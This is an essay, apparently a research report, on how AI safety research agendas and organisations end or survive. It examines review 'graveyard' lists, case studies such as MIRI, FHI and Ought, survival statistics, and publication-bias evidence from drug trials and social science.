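The graveyard in the 2024 edition includes the Future of Humanity Institute, the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Krueger's lab at Cambridge, and one strand of work by the Alignment of Complex Systems group, on how language models interact with each other. The remaining entry, which the compilers called "old-school OpenAI", covers two team names and 14 people, most of whom had left the company.

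These five agendas did not all fail. Krueger's lab had moved to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and appears under Mila in the main list of the same edition. Some of MIRI's agent foundations researchers were continuing their work elsewhere. Only the work on interactions between language models seems to have stopped, though the group's leader, Jan Kulveit, returned in the 2025 edition, a year later, under a heading about systems of many AIs.

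The 2025 graveyard has only two entries. One is half of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, including its work on JEPA models. The other is "science of evals", the attempt to make tests of AI systems more scientifically rigorous. Neither had its own entry in the 2023 or 2024 editions, so the 2025 graveyard doesn't record the end of any agenda that a reader could have looked up in them.

### Eleven small agendas from 2023

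Either very few agendas ended, or the graveyard lists missed some that did. One way to check is to look for a group of agendas from the 2023 edition in the later ones. Picking well-known agendas would bring back the usual selection bias, so the table below includes all eleven that the compilers estimated had two or fewer full-time people. Small agendas are probably the most likely to vanish, so the results are weak evidence about large ones.

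An agenda counts as active here if the 2025 edition lists it under much the same name, and as absorbed if it became part of a broader heading. It counts as ended if someone publicly explained why it ended, and as silent if it disappears from the reviews without explanation.

| Agenda in 2023 | What it was trying to do | Status by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for them to be aligned | Active |
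| Natural abstractions | Find out whether different minds learn the same basic concepts | Active |
| Mild optimisation | Make AI that settles for a good result instead of pushing a goal to extremes | Active |
| Supervising AIs improving AIs | Track how models' behaviour drifts as they help to train themselves | Active |
| Social-instinct AGI | Learn from the brain circuits behind human social instincts | Renamed "Brainlike-AGI Safety" |
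| Provably safe systems | Let an AI act only when it can prove that the action is safe | Absorbed into "Guaranteed-Safe AI" |
| Sharp left turn project | Understand what happens if an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow its safeguards | Ended, with a post-mortem |
| Boundaries | Describe mathematically what separates an agent from its surroundings | Silent after 2024 |
| Disempowerment formalism | Define precisely what it means to lose power | Silent after 2023 |
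| Performative prediction | Stop AI forecasters from influencing the events they predict | Silent after 2023 |
| Levoso's algorithm interpretability | Check whether a Google model really learns how to learn | Silent after 2023 |

Six of the eleven agendas were still going in some form. Between one (9%) and five (45%) ended within two years, depending on how many of the four with no further sign of activity stopped rather than carried on somewhere the compilers didn't look.

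Neither graveyard includes any of these five. The sharp left turn project had published a post-mortem, which the 2023 edition listed among the project's outputs, but the next edition omitted the project without explanation. In 2024 the compilers said they had moved agendas with no public output to a separate list, but that list contains only two, both from large companies (Anthropic and xAI). The three small agendas that went silent after 2023 had about $180,000 of funding between them, so their funders may well know what happened, but readers can't find out from the reviews.

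Silence about an agenda is weak evidence that it stopped. *Methodology* warns readers not to infer much from a missing paper or researcher. Byrnes would have counted as silent in 2024 if he hadn't noticed that he had been left out.

The "active" label can also mislead, because much of the work under an agenda's name may be new, as seems to have happened with mild optimisation. The 2024 edition named three people working on it. None of them led any of the four papers listed under that heading in 2025, when the estimated number of people had risen to between 10 and 50, with Google DeepMind as the funder.

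### What happened to larger agendas

Some bigger agendas also merged. In 2023 the Open Agency Architecture, a plan to have AI build a detailed model of the world and then check its own actions against that model, had very roughly £50 million in funding. The compilers hoped it would merge with the provably safe systems agenda, and by 2024 both were part of what is now called guaranteed-safe AI.

Shard theory, the idea that an AI's behaviour comes from many competing influences learned in training, broke up more gradually. The 2023 compilers estimated that four people were working on it. The 2024 edition listed its "descendents" and described them as more of an experimental agenda. In 2025 shard theory was only a cross-reference under research on shaping models' characters, while gradient routing, one of the methods that had grown out of it, appeared under research on removing dangerous knowledge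 from models. It is hard to say whether or when shard theory ended.

Concept extrapolation, which aims to make AI apply human concepts sensibly in unfamiliar situations, disappeared in 2024. Its main researcher, Stuart Armstrong, was listed in 2025 under a heading about adjusting models early in their training.

The AI company Conjecture had about 11 people working on AI that imitates human reasoning in 2023, but the compilers found no public technical output from this agenda in 2025. Leap, a startup selling tools for looking inside AI models, had raised at least $425,000. Question-answer counterfactual intervals, a proposal for getting an AI to work out its own goal from a fully mathematical definition, had received at least $438,000. Both were in the main list in 2024, but in 2025 neither was in the main list, the graveyard or the list of groups without public output.

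### How the 2025 categories break the trail

Some of these agendas may have disappeared because the compilers changed their categories. In the first two editions, a researcher or organisation with a distinctive approach often had its own entry. Arb Research made the 2025 entries "less charisma-based and more about solution type". It also replaced the list's main divisions, which in the first edition separated attempts to understand AI systems from attempts to control them. The 2025 edition separates methods that look inside a model from methods that only use its behaviour.

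This makes it easier to find everyone working on a problem but harder to find out what became of a particular group. EleutherAI, a research nonprofit, had an entry for its work on looking inside models in 2023, when the compilers counted about 12 staff, and in 2024, when they counted six. It has none in 2025. Papers by Nora Belrose, one of its leading researchers, appear under at least four headings, and a reader can't tell from them whether the team grew, shrank or split up.

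The new categories also make endings rarer, because a type of solution ends only when everyone working on it stops, while one person's agenda ends when that person stops. This may partly explain why the graveyard shrank between 2024 and 2025, even though the compilers believe the field is growing by about 20% a year and it presumably has more projects that could end. They describe their categories as specific to 2025 and expect to change them again, so the next edition may be just as hard to compare with this one.

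### Superalignment

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows why it matters whether one tracks teams or agendas. OpenAI set up the team in 2023 to prepare for AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person and help people solve the rest of the problem. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The compilers estimated that the team had about 30 people that year.

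By the end of 2024 the team no longer existed. However, the 2024 edition put only "the name" of the team in its graveyard and kept automated alignment research at OpenAI in its main list, with an estimated 10 to 50 people. A reader asked, "Not just the name but the team, correct?" The reader understood from press coverage that OpenAI had dissolved the team completely, that the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and that Leike had accused the company of not providing the promised computing power even before then. The reader had not seen any new work from OpenAI towards an automated alignment researcher.

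One of the compilers replied that another group at OpenAI was continuing some of the work but, more importantly, that work on the agenda was continuing elsewhere even though the team was gone. The reader agreed. Both were right, and the entry had been confusing because it used the same name for a team, a promise and a research idea.

OpenAI's Superalignment team ended after about a year, but a list of agendas rather than teams would show its work as surviving. That work may have been shrinking. In 2025, Arb Research found no named successor to the team at OpenAI. Weak-to-strong generalisation, the team's approach of having weaker AI models supervise stronger ones, still had its own heading, but the estimated number of people working on it had fallen from 10–50 to 2–20. These estimates are rough, and some of the people may have moved to neighbouring headings.

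### MIRI's undisclosed research

Researchers occasionally say publicly that something hasn't worked. In 2017, MIRI began new research directions and kept most of the details private. In December 2020, its executive director, Nate Soares, reported that this research had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2020). He meant that he and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus.

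This admission is unusually frank for an organisation that depends on donations, though the wording was softer elsewhere. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) opened by describing "limited progress" on the research its leaders had been most excited about, and MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) mentioned "less concrete progress than we expected". A reader who skimmed only the newsletter might have thought the work was only running late.

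The statement is enough to count one more failed research effort, but it does much less to help other researchers avoid the same mistake, because outsiders knew so little about what MIRI had tried. They also couldn't judge whether the approach was hopeless or two people had lost faith in it too early. MIRI's next strategy update didn't come until 2024. In it, MIRI repeated Soares's verdict and said it should just drop any old strategy that turned out to be wrong and move on.

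MIRI's agent foundations research, which tries to work out mathematically what agents and goals are, was separate from the directions that failed. MIRI continued it after 2020 and dropped it in 2024. A reader could easily mistake the 2020 and 2024 announcements for reports of the same event.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

A far more informative report, from Google DeepMind in 2025, concerned sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for reading what is going on inside a language model. A model represents many concepts at once in overlapping patterns of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite those numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as deception, so that they can watch for it.

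Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that differed from the training examples. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal numbers, did better and took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment".

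Unlike MIRI in its statement, the team reported what it tried, what it compared the method with and what it did next, so other researchers can check the result or argue that the test was unfair.

Two other papers also cast doubt on sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found several uses for which the method looked promising at first, such as spotting poor-quality data, but simpler methods then did about as well. The paper did not rule out that sparse autoencoders would help with other tasks. Its evidence is not entirely independent, since two of the DeepMind researchers co-wrote it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a major machine learning conference in 2026, reported a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, even though they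 accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

DeepMind's change of priorities didn't end the agenda. The 2025 edition lists 44 papers on this family of methods and estimates that 50 to 100 people were working on it, up from 10 to 50 the year before. Some of those papers must have been under way before the negative results came out, and several are critical. But if DeepMind had been the only group doing this research and had moved on quietly, the agenda would have looked just like the silent ones from 2023.

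### Why researchers rarely announce an ending

One obstacle to publishing a negative result is that it may not suit the usual formats. Smith and colleagues didn't think their material was a good fit for a paper, so they published it as an informal report. DeepMind is in a position to do that, but a doctoral student who needs papers to get a job may reasonably spend the time on something else.

A convincing negative result can also take more work than a positive one. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how good early results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) repeatedly fooled the researchers, then disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline. Someone who stopped at the early results would have had a success to publish. The researchers were discouraged because "we really wanted SAEs to win", but they came to see a careful negative result as a useful contribution.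 Despite a large literature on SAEs, only one study published before 2025 seems to have shown that they didn't help with a practical task.

Money probably matters as well. When MIRI announced its failure, it also said that its funding was good and it wasn't running a fundraiser that winter. DeepMind's researchers had salaries from Google. Two cases can't prove much, but most public announcements that an agenda has ended may well come from people with secure funding. A researcher on a one-year grant takes a bigger risk by telling funders that last year's idea was a dead end, and it is easier to rename the idea or let it drop.

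Often there is also no clear moment to announce that an agenda has been dropped. DeepMind's team had lowered a priority, and shard theory had turned into several other things. People may believe they will return to an agenda next year, and realise they won't only after they have changed jobs.

### Good bets and revivals

The agendas that were dropped may still have been worth pursuing. If researchers try ten independent ideas, each worth trying but with only a one in ten chance of working, there is about a one in three chance that all ten will fail.

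A MIRI employee made this kind of argument in a comment on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025). The employee called a research push in 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. (It isn't clear how far this push overlapped with the work Soares had already given up on.) The employee also called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI safety discuss agents. These were personal opinions, not MIRI's official position, and an employee has obvious reasons to be generous. The claim about agent foundations is easier to check because that team published its work. To judge the 2020–2021 push, an outsider would need to know what MIRI expected from it and what the alternatives were.

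An agenda that seems to have been dropped can return within a year. In 2023 Anthropic had an agenda called externalised reasoning oversight, which meant getting a model to write out its reasoning in plain language and checking that reasoning for signs of danger. In 2024 the compilers found no public output from it. By then, however, AI companies had started to release models that reason at length in words before they answer, which gave overseers much more to read. The 2025 edition lists essentially the same idea as chain of thought monitoring, with 17 papers, an estimated 10 to 100 people, and funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

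Agent foundations also recovered, at least as a subject. A year after MIRI's team was listed in the graveyard, the field had its own heading with ten papers. Abram Demski, one of the researchers listed there, wrote that he and his colleagues had drifted apart for years, but that this had begun to reverse that spring and their separate lines of work seemed to be converging again.

Whether a dropped agenda deserves another try depends largely on why people dropped it. If it lost to a simpler method in a fair test, a newcomer should have a reason to expect a different result. If its only researcher ran out of money, the idea may be as good as it ever was. A newcomer can't tell from the reviews which of these happened to the four silent agendas in the table.

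## Organisations that closed, and organisations that survived without results

Organisations are easier to follow than research agendas. Each has a name, usually a website and often an entry in a public register, so an outsider can generally find out whether it still exists. It takes much longer to find out whether it has achieved anything, so people may be tempted to treat survival as a sign of success.

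### The map and its graveyard

The AISafety.com map, a popular guide to the field, had about 300 entries in March 2026, including research groups, funders, training programmes and blogs. It keeps discontinued projects in a separate graveyard because its makers saw value in being able to view them, according to *Map of AI Safety v2*, the announcement of the current version. A directory that deleted closed projects would give no sign that they had existed.

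However, the ordinary entries that March still included some dormant projects, among them Arbital, a website for explanations whose post-mortem had come out eight years earlier, and Paul Christiano's blog, which the map described as no longer active. It makes sense to keep them there, because the map is meant to help newcomers find things and they can still learn a lot from old articles. But someone who counted the entries to see how many projects had survived would wrongly include both.

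The map's maintainers plan to check it for broken links every month and review all of it every three months. The monthly check will find websites that have gone offline, but a website can stay online for years after everyone behind it has left.

Groups that closed very quickly may not be in either part of the map. *AI Safety World* gives the rules for what seems to be an earlier version. An entry had to be active and to have already produced something, such as a paper, with exceptions for some new groups whose founders had a good record. Suppose that of 100 new groups, 20 close without producing anything, 30 close after producing something, and 50 are still open. Even if the graveyard included every former entry, the map would show 50 survivors out of 80, or 63%, when the true rate is 50%.

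### An influential institute that closed

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with enough money to employ a few people for three years. At first the institute worked mainly on the ethics of improving human abilities through technology. It moved towards AI around 2011, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

By then the institute's people and ideas had spread widely. The Centre for the Governance of AI, now a separate organisation, began there. Jan Leike worked there before helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback. Owain Evans and two research scholars helped to build a test that developers still use to check whether AI models give truthful answers. The forum LessWrong grew out of a blog that the institute helped to start in 2006.

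The Future of Humanity Institute closed for reasons that had little to do with its results, so its closure is not a sign that it failed. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The university told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

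Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, found plenty to blame at both the institute and the university. Staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they had read and written to get one small grant paid into their account. Oxford's administrators complained about staff who travelled without risk assessments, and about a SIM card that the institute bought for a guest and never cancelled, leaving the faculty to pay the bill. In his 2021 resignation letter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a senior researcher, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management, including his neglect of the institute's relationship with the university.

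A former assistant director told Ough that the philosophers wanted well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". An organisation can succeed by its own standard and still lose the support of the people who decide whether it continues.

The institute's last years also show how misleading survival can be. It was still open in 2023, although one researcher described it as dying slowly. By June 2022 its headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. It had earlier lost the chance to expand a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, because accepting the money through the university would have been too difficult.

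Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, took comfort in knowing that the institute "did not live past its time". Bostrom seems to have felt differently about the final years, as he told Ough that he wished he had ended it in 2019 or 2020. Sandberg had worked there since 2006 and warned readers that his history was neither unbiased nor complete. He is not the only source for the claim that the institute had wide influence, but it is hard to know how much later AI safety work would have happened without the institute. Other people were already writing about the dangers of AI, and some of the institute's researchers would probably have done important work elsewhere.

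Very few closed organisations leave a long history by a senior member, a magazine article and a website that lists their best papers. The institute has all of these because it was already famous. Its closure is therefore unusually easy to study, but it is a poor guide to what most closed organisations achieved.

### A nonprofit that became a company

Ought was a nonprofit lab that worked on getting AI systems to help people reason well. Its main product was Elicit, a research assistant that finds academic papers and extracts information from them. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company, transferred most of its staff there and kept a stake in it.

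Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, three board members with no financial interest in the company, made the decision to sell. All three had been Future of Life Institute grantees in 2015. They had legal advice and an independent valuation. Without such safeguards, a charity's staff could sell its best asset cheaply to themselves.

Most of Ought's staff left to join Elicit, which announced $9 million of investment and said that more than 200,000 researchers were using it each month. Very little ended for Elicit's users, though in a register of nonprofits the move might look like an organisation fading away. In March 2026, the AISafety.com map still listed Ought as a research lab and had no separate entry for Elicit.

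Elicit's users are good evidence that it is useful, but not that Ought made AI safer. Two months before the sale, the Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) described a recommended grant of $358,000 for general support. It mentioned both Elicit and Ought's research, which favoured supervising how an AI system reaches an answer as well as the answer itself. The hope was that this would prevent accidents in which a system gets good results by methods nobody understands or would approve of. Judging that part of Ought's work would require knowing whether other AI developers had adopted the idea because of Ought.

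### A fundraiser that went on too long

The reference page *Raising for Effective Giving* describes a project of the same name that aimed to persuade poker professionals to pledge part of their income to effective charities. The project started in 2014 and raised $25 million. That is a large sum for a small charity, and the project raised a lot for each dollar it spent.

A co-founder who helped run it nevertheless cited it as a failure in answer to Hobbhahn's forum question. The poker industry was small, so the project had little room to grow, and other fundraisers and entrepreneurs had brought in billions. The co-founder had been unwilling to admit that the results were only mediocre. A successor eventually ended the project, and the co-founder now thinks that was right.

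The co-founder thought that some of the worst failures are projects that go fairly well and so keep talented people busy for years. Staff can move on when a project collapses, but moderate results give them a reason to stay and give donors a reason to renew their support. Nobody has a reason to write a post-mortem of such a project.

The verdict may be too harsh. The co-founder partly had in mind the large sums that donors were expected to give in future, and probably wrote the answer before FTX's collapse wiped out much of that money. $25 million looks more impressive next to what remained. The good it did also depended on what the charities that received it could do with it, regardless of how much anyone else was raising. The project achieved little only if its staff could have achieved much more elsewhere.

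Outsiders could also easily have missed that the project had ended, because the reference page, last edited in January 2022, describes it in the present tense. *Effective Altruism Foundation* lists the project's parent organisation as inactive as of 2025 and says that the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict involving advanced AI, continues a similar mission.

### What survival can show

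EA Ventures, which tried to connect donors with new projects, and EA Grants, which funded small projects, both ended, and someone who had written evaluations of both said it was fair to call them failures. The same evaluator thought several projects in the effective altruism movement that hadn't failed had serious and repeated problems, so the survivors weren't necessarily well run. Some EA Grants recipients may have done excellent work with the money, in which case the scheme failed as an organisation but was a better use of donations than its reputation suggests.

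These cases cover all four combinations of survival and achievement:

| | Achieved much | Achieved little |
|---|---|---|
| **Survived** | Ought's work, continued by Elicit, if wide use counts as an achievement | Raising for Effective Giving in its later years, by its co-founder's standard |
| **Closed** | Future of Humanity Institute | EA Ventures and EA Grants, by an outsider's judgment |

The top right cell is the hardest to fill with organisations that are still open. Their staff have jobs to protect, and their funders would have to admit that they renewed a disappointing grant. An outsider who names one risks being unfair to a group whose best work is confidential or not yet published. Raising for Effective Giving is in that cell only because someone who had run it was willing to criticise it after it ended.

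An invented example shows how little survival may reveal. Suppose 30 of 100 organisations achieve a lot, and 80% of those are still open after five years. Of the 70 that achieve little, 60% are still open. There are then 66 survivors, of which 24 have achieved a lot:

| | Achieved much | Achieved little | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still open | 24 | 42 | 66 |
| Closed | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

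Counting every survivor as a success would give a success rate of 66% instead of 30%. An organisation that is still open is only slightly more likely to have achieved a lot than organisations overall, at 36% compared with 30%. Survival would be better evidence of achievement if funders were quicker to stop supporting weak organisations. If only 10% of the weaker ones lasted five years, 24 of the 31 survivors, or 77%, would have achieved a lot.

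So the value of survival as evidence depends on who decides which organisations continue and what they know. A charity with hundreds of paying customers has to satisfy them, but an AI safety group may need to convince only one or two funders, who have trouble measuring its results, or a university faculty with different priorities.

### Estimating survival among young organisations

Karolina Sarek's count for Charity Entrepreneurship is one of the few records that separate survival from achievement. One in five of its charities had closed within 24 months, and half of the survivors were on course to be among the best in their fields. Counting every survivor as a success would therefore have doubled the success rate.

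A newer figure for closures dates from after the programme renamed itself AIM. Joey Savoie, one of its founders, commented on *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations* that closing two charities out of a group of six after two years would be about double the actual rate. That implies roughly one closure in six, compared with Sarek's one in five. In groups of five or six, both figures come to about one charity, so they do not show that survival has improved. They also do not transfer easily to AI safety, because most of the programme's charities work in other fields, such as global health, where results are easier to measure.

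Even a simple closure rate can be misleading when many organisations are young. A group founded last month will almost certainly be open today, but that is no evidence that it will last three years. In a fast-growing field, such groups can make up a large part of any list and make survival look much more likely than it is.

The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive when a study ends. It counts an organisation only for the years in which someone could have seen it close. For each year of age, it calculates the share of organisations reaching that age that stayed open through the year. It then multiplies these shares together.

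Suppose there are 20 organisations, and closures happen only at the end of a full year of operation. At the end of their first year, two of the 20 close. Another eight are still open but less than two years old, so they drop out of the calculation. Ten are left to observe at the end of their second year, and two of them close. Three more drop out because they are open but less than three years old. At the end of the third year, one of the remaining five closes.

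| Age | Organisations observed | Closed | Share surviving that year | Share surviving since founding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 years | 10 | 2 | 80% | 72% |
| 3 years | 5 | 1 | 80% | 58% |

The estimated chance of surviving three years is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 58%. A simple count would give 75%, because 15 of the 20 organisations are open today, but 11 of those are too young to show whether they will last three years. Leaving out those 11 would also give the wrong figure. Four of the remaining nine lasted more than three years, or 44%, which is too low because it includes every early closure but leaves out many organisations that survived past the same age.

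The 58% estimate is very rough because there are so few organisations. The standard formula gives a 95% range of about 26% to 90%, which is wide mostly because the last step depends on only five organisations. One more closure among those five would have lowered the estimate to 43%.

The method also assumes that young organisations will close at the same rate as older ones did at their age. That is doubtful in AI safety, where a group that turned two just after FTX collapsed had a much harder time raising money than one that turned two a year earlier. Separate estimates for organisations founded in different periods would be better, but each would rest on even fewer cases.

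The calculation also can't correct for closures that nobody noticed. If three of the eight youngest organisations had stopped work at the end of their first year but left their websites up, the three-year estimate would fall from 58% to 48%. When an assessor can't tell whether some silent groups have closed, worst-case and best-case bounds are safer than a single estimate.

Groups that closed before they were listed are a separate problem. If a directory admits organisations only once they have produced something, and a group joined 18 months after its founding, users of the directory could not have seen it close before then, so the calculation should include it from 18 months rather than from its founding. The result will still leave out groups that never produced anything, unless another record, such as a funder's list of grants, includes them.

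An assessor has to decide what counts as closing before calculating anything. A name can disappear while some of the work continues, as happened with OpenAI's Superalignment team. When the Transformative AI Fund took over much of the Long-Term Future Fund's role, some of the old managers planned to continue making grants part-time elsewhere. Giving What We Can decided that its evaluation of the old fund didn't apply to the new one, because the team and scope had changed. That seems right for a donor who wants to know whom to trust. Someone studying whether small AI safety projects can still find funding would be more interested in what continued.

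Ought is the reverse case, since most of its staff and its product moved to an organisation with a different name and legal form. It is reasonable to treat a successor as the same organisation if most of the staff and work moved to it. By that rule Ought survived as Elicit, while the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Humanity Institute closed. Other rules are defensible, but choosing one after seeing the results would make it easy to describe an embarrassing closure as a transition.

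### Closing too early or too late

People in the effective altruism movement often praise founders who close a disappointing project and explain why. This praise makes failures more visible and may also lead more projects to close. *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, a tentative post from an anonymous account, asked whether the praise had gone too far. Its example was the Center for Effective Aid Policy, a charity from Savoie's programme that tried to improve governments' foreign aid spending. The charity's closure announcement was very popular on the forum.

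From the outside, the charity had seemed to be building relationships and expertise in a field where results can take years. The post argued that an ambitious project will often look like a failure early on even if it was a good bet. A project with a 20% chance of transforming a field will most likely disappoint, and for the first few years the one in five that will succeed may look much like the other four. Quitting whenever early results are poor would eliminate some of the rare successes that make hits-based giving worthwhile. The post mentioned AI safety as another area where this could happen.

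Savoie disagreed, writing that even in his own programme "people still err too much on the side of keeping projects running". He thought the important question was whether the same money and people could do more good elsewhere, which can be true even when a project still has a real chance of success. In a group of six charities, he would expect much more impact if the weakest two closed after two years and their staff and funding went to the best two.

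Suppose that keeping a struggling charity going costs $500,000 and gives it a 20% chance of doing $5 million worth of good. The expected benefit is $1 million, so continuing looks worthwhile. But if the best charity in the group could do $2 million worth of good with the same $500,000, closing the struggling one would be better. A founder who considers only their own charity will reach a different answer from a funder who can choose between them.

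Other commenters pointed out that resources don't always move so easily. A foundation outside the movement might support a maternal health charity but have no interest in the programme's other projects, so closing the charity would lose that money. Such funders often want to see three or four years of work before they give much, so a charity that closes after two may never find out whether it could have attracted them.

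Savoie guessed that about 75% of founders who close a charity go on to do something most people would consider very high-impact, often at another of the programme's charities. The original poster replied that those jobs already attract excellent applicants. If someone almost as good would have filled the job, the gain from closing is smaller than it looks.

Savoie was in a much better position to judge his own programme than an anonymous outsider, and his argument about alternatives is strong where a funder can move the money. His argument also means that a rise in closures could be good news. If the programme followed his advice, its closure rate would double from about 17% to 33%, while its charities did more good overall. A funder judged on how many of its projects survive would have a reason to close fewer of them.

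His argument is harder to apply in AI safety because it requires identifying the two weakest of six projects after two years. In its first two years, the Future of Humanity Institute produced dozens of papers, many on topics it later abandoned, and its most influential book did not appear for another seven years. Sandberg recalls that some of the early papers served mainly to meet grant requirements, and that people worried about the institute's lack of focus.

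This argument for patience is weaker than it looks, because it relies on an institute that people remember for its eventual success. Testing it would require finding all the groups that looked unfocused after two years, including those that continued for another seven and produced little.

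## How complete records were built elsewhere, and what one for AI safety would need

AI safety has no equivalent of the list of trials that drug regulators keep. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it plans to use in its application, and must specify beforehand how it will collect and analyse the data. It must then report the results by that method, even if they are disappointing. Companies therefore can't edit the FDA's record of attempts once they know how a trial turned out.

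### The 74 antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared this record with what doctors could read in journals. The FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. For each trial, the researchers searched databases and reference lists for a matching article. If they found none, they contacted the manufacturer, and as a last resort sent a certified letter with a deadline to reply.

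| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 positive results out of 51, or 94%. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%.

Missing trials account for only about half of that gap. The FDA judged 37 of the 51 published trials positive, or 73%. The rest of the gap, from 73% to 94%, comes from 11 articles that presented an unsuccessful trial as a success. All 11 highlighted a favourable result that was not the one the company had originally chosen as the main test. Nine left out the result of the main test, and two played it down. A complete list of AI safety projects would have the same weakness if the people who ran them could decide afterwards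 what their goals had been.

Each drug beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials, but the average effect looked 32% larger in the journals than it was. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing results or editors had rejected them. They also ignored articles that covered several trials, so some of the 23 trials they counted as unpublished had probably appeared in print.

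Reporting has since improved. In an update on newer antidepressants, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones, compared with 3 of 36 earlier. The other 8 negative trials were still missing or misdescribed.

### Survey experiments that nobody wrote up

Social scientists have no regulator, but some share a funder that keeps a full archive. An American programme called TESS pays for experiments within national opinion surveys, such as showing different people different wordings of a question. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, followed up the 249 experiments TESS ran from 2002 to 2012. They searched for resulting papers, then emailed the original researchers about more than 100 experiments for which they had found none. This gave them usable information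 on 221 of the 249.

| Were the researchers' hypotheses supported? | Experiments | Never written up | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or most were | 91 | 4% | 62% |
| Mixed results | 82 | 12% | 49% |
| All or most were not | 48 | 65% | 21% |

Reviewers had approved every experiment in advance, and the same company ran nearly all the surveys, so poor quality is unlikely to explain the difference. Editors' decisions don't seem to explain it either, since most of the missing results had never reached an editor. Among the written-up experiments, journals published 59% of those with unsupported hypotheses and 64% of those with supported ones, not a significant difference.

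Twenty-six researchers explained why they hadn't written up studies that didn't support their hypotheses. Fifteen thought that nobody would publish the results, even if they found them interesting. Nine had turned to other projects. The other two had later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

A project that finds no support for its hypothesis can still be very useful, but only if other people hear about the result. A new journal for negative results in AI safety would probably attract few papers unless researchers also had a reason to write them. Franco and colleagues suggested that funders could penalise people who never write up their results. A milder version would hold back the last tenth of each grant until the researcher submits a one-page report.

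### Applicants who narrowly missed out

Measuring what funding changed requires comparing funded applicants with those who almost got the money, so even a complete list of funded projects isn't enough. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, makes this comparison possible because it scores applications and mostly funds those that score better than a cut-off.

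*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared junior scientists who had scored just above the cut-off (narrow winners) with those who had scored just below it (near misses). Over the next ten years, the narrow winners and the near misses who stayed active published similar numbers of papers per person. In the first five years, 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers and 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field from the same year.

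This comparison has its own survivorship bias, so it doesn't by itself show that rejection is good for scientists. It includes only people who applied for or received NIH grants again, and a near miss gave a scientist more than a 10% chance of leaving the NIH system for good. If the weaker scientists were the ones who left, those who remained would look better even if rejection had taught them nothing. These departures probably don't explain the whole gap. The scientists who left would have to make up about 17% of the near misses to close it, even if they would all have kept publishing at the same rate without a single hit.

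AI safety funders could make similar comparisons. Grantmaking.ai, a small programme that gave away $1 million in 2026, received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91 and it funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated guide to the field's funders. In 2028, someone could compare how the funded projects and the endorsed but unfunded ones had done.

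The answer would be rough, because with groups this small, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points in success rates could easily be due to chance. Some of the 58 may also have found money elsewhere, especially since Lightcone Commons, a larger funding programme, imports applications from grantmaking.ai. If so, the comparison would understate what a grant achieves.

### Listing every project

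A record for AI safety would start from funders' own databases, which are a better starting point than they were a few years ago. Manifund, a platform where anyone can see which projects donors support, has combined many of them into *Trace*, which covers more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders. AI does most of the sorting by cause, and *Trace* includes guessed totals for funders that don't report their donations. These totals help estimate how much money the field has, but they don't identify individual grants whose results could be graded.

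Manifund described what the main funders had published by 1 November 2026:

| Funder | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 75 grants worth $240.6 million from its main AI fund so far in 2026 | Three large grants it has announced, including $160 million to the AI safety organisation Resolution |
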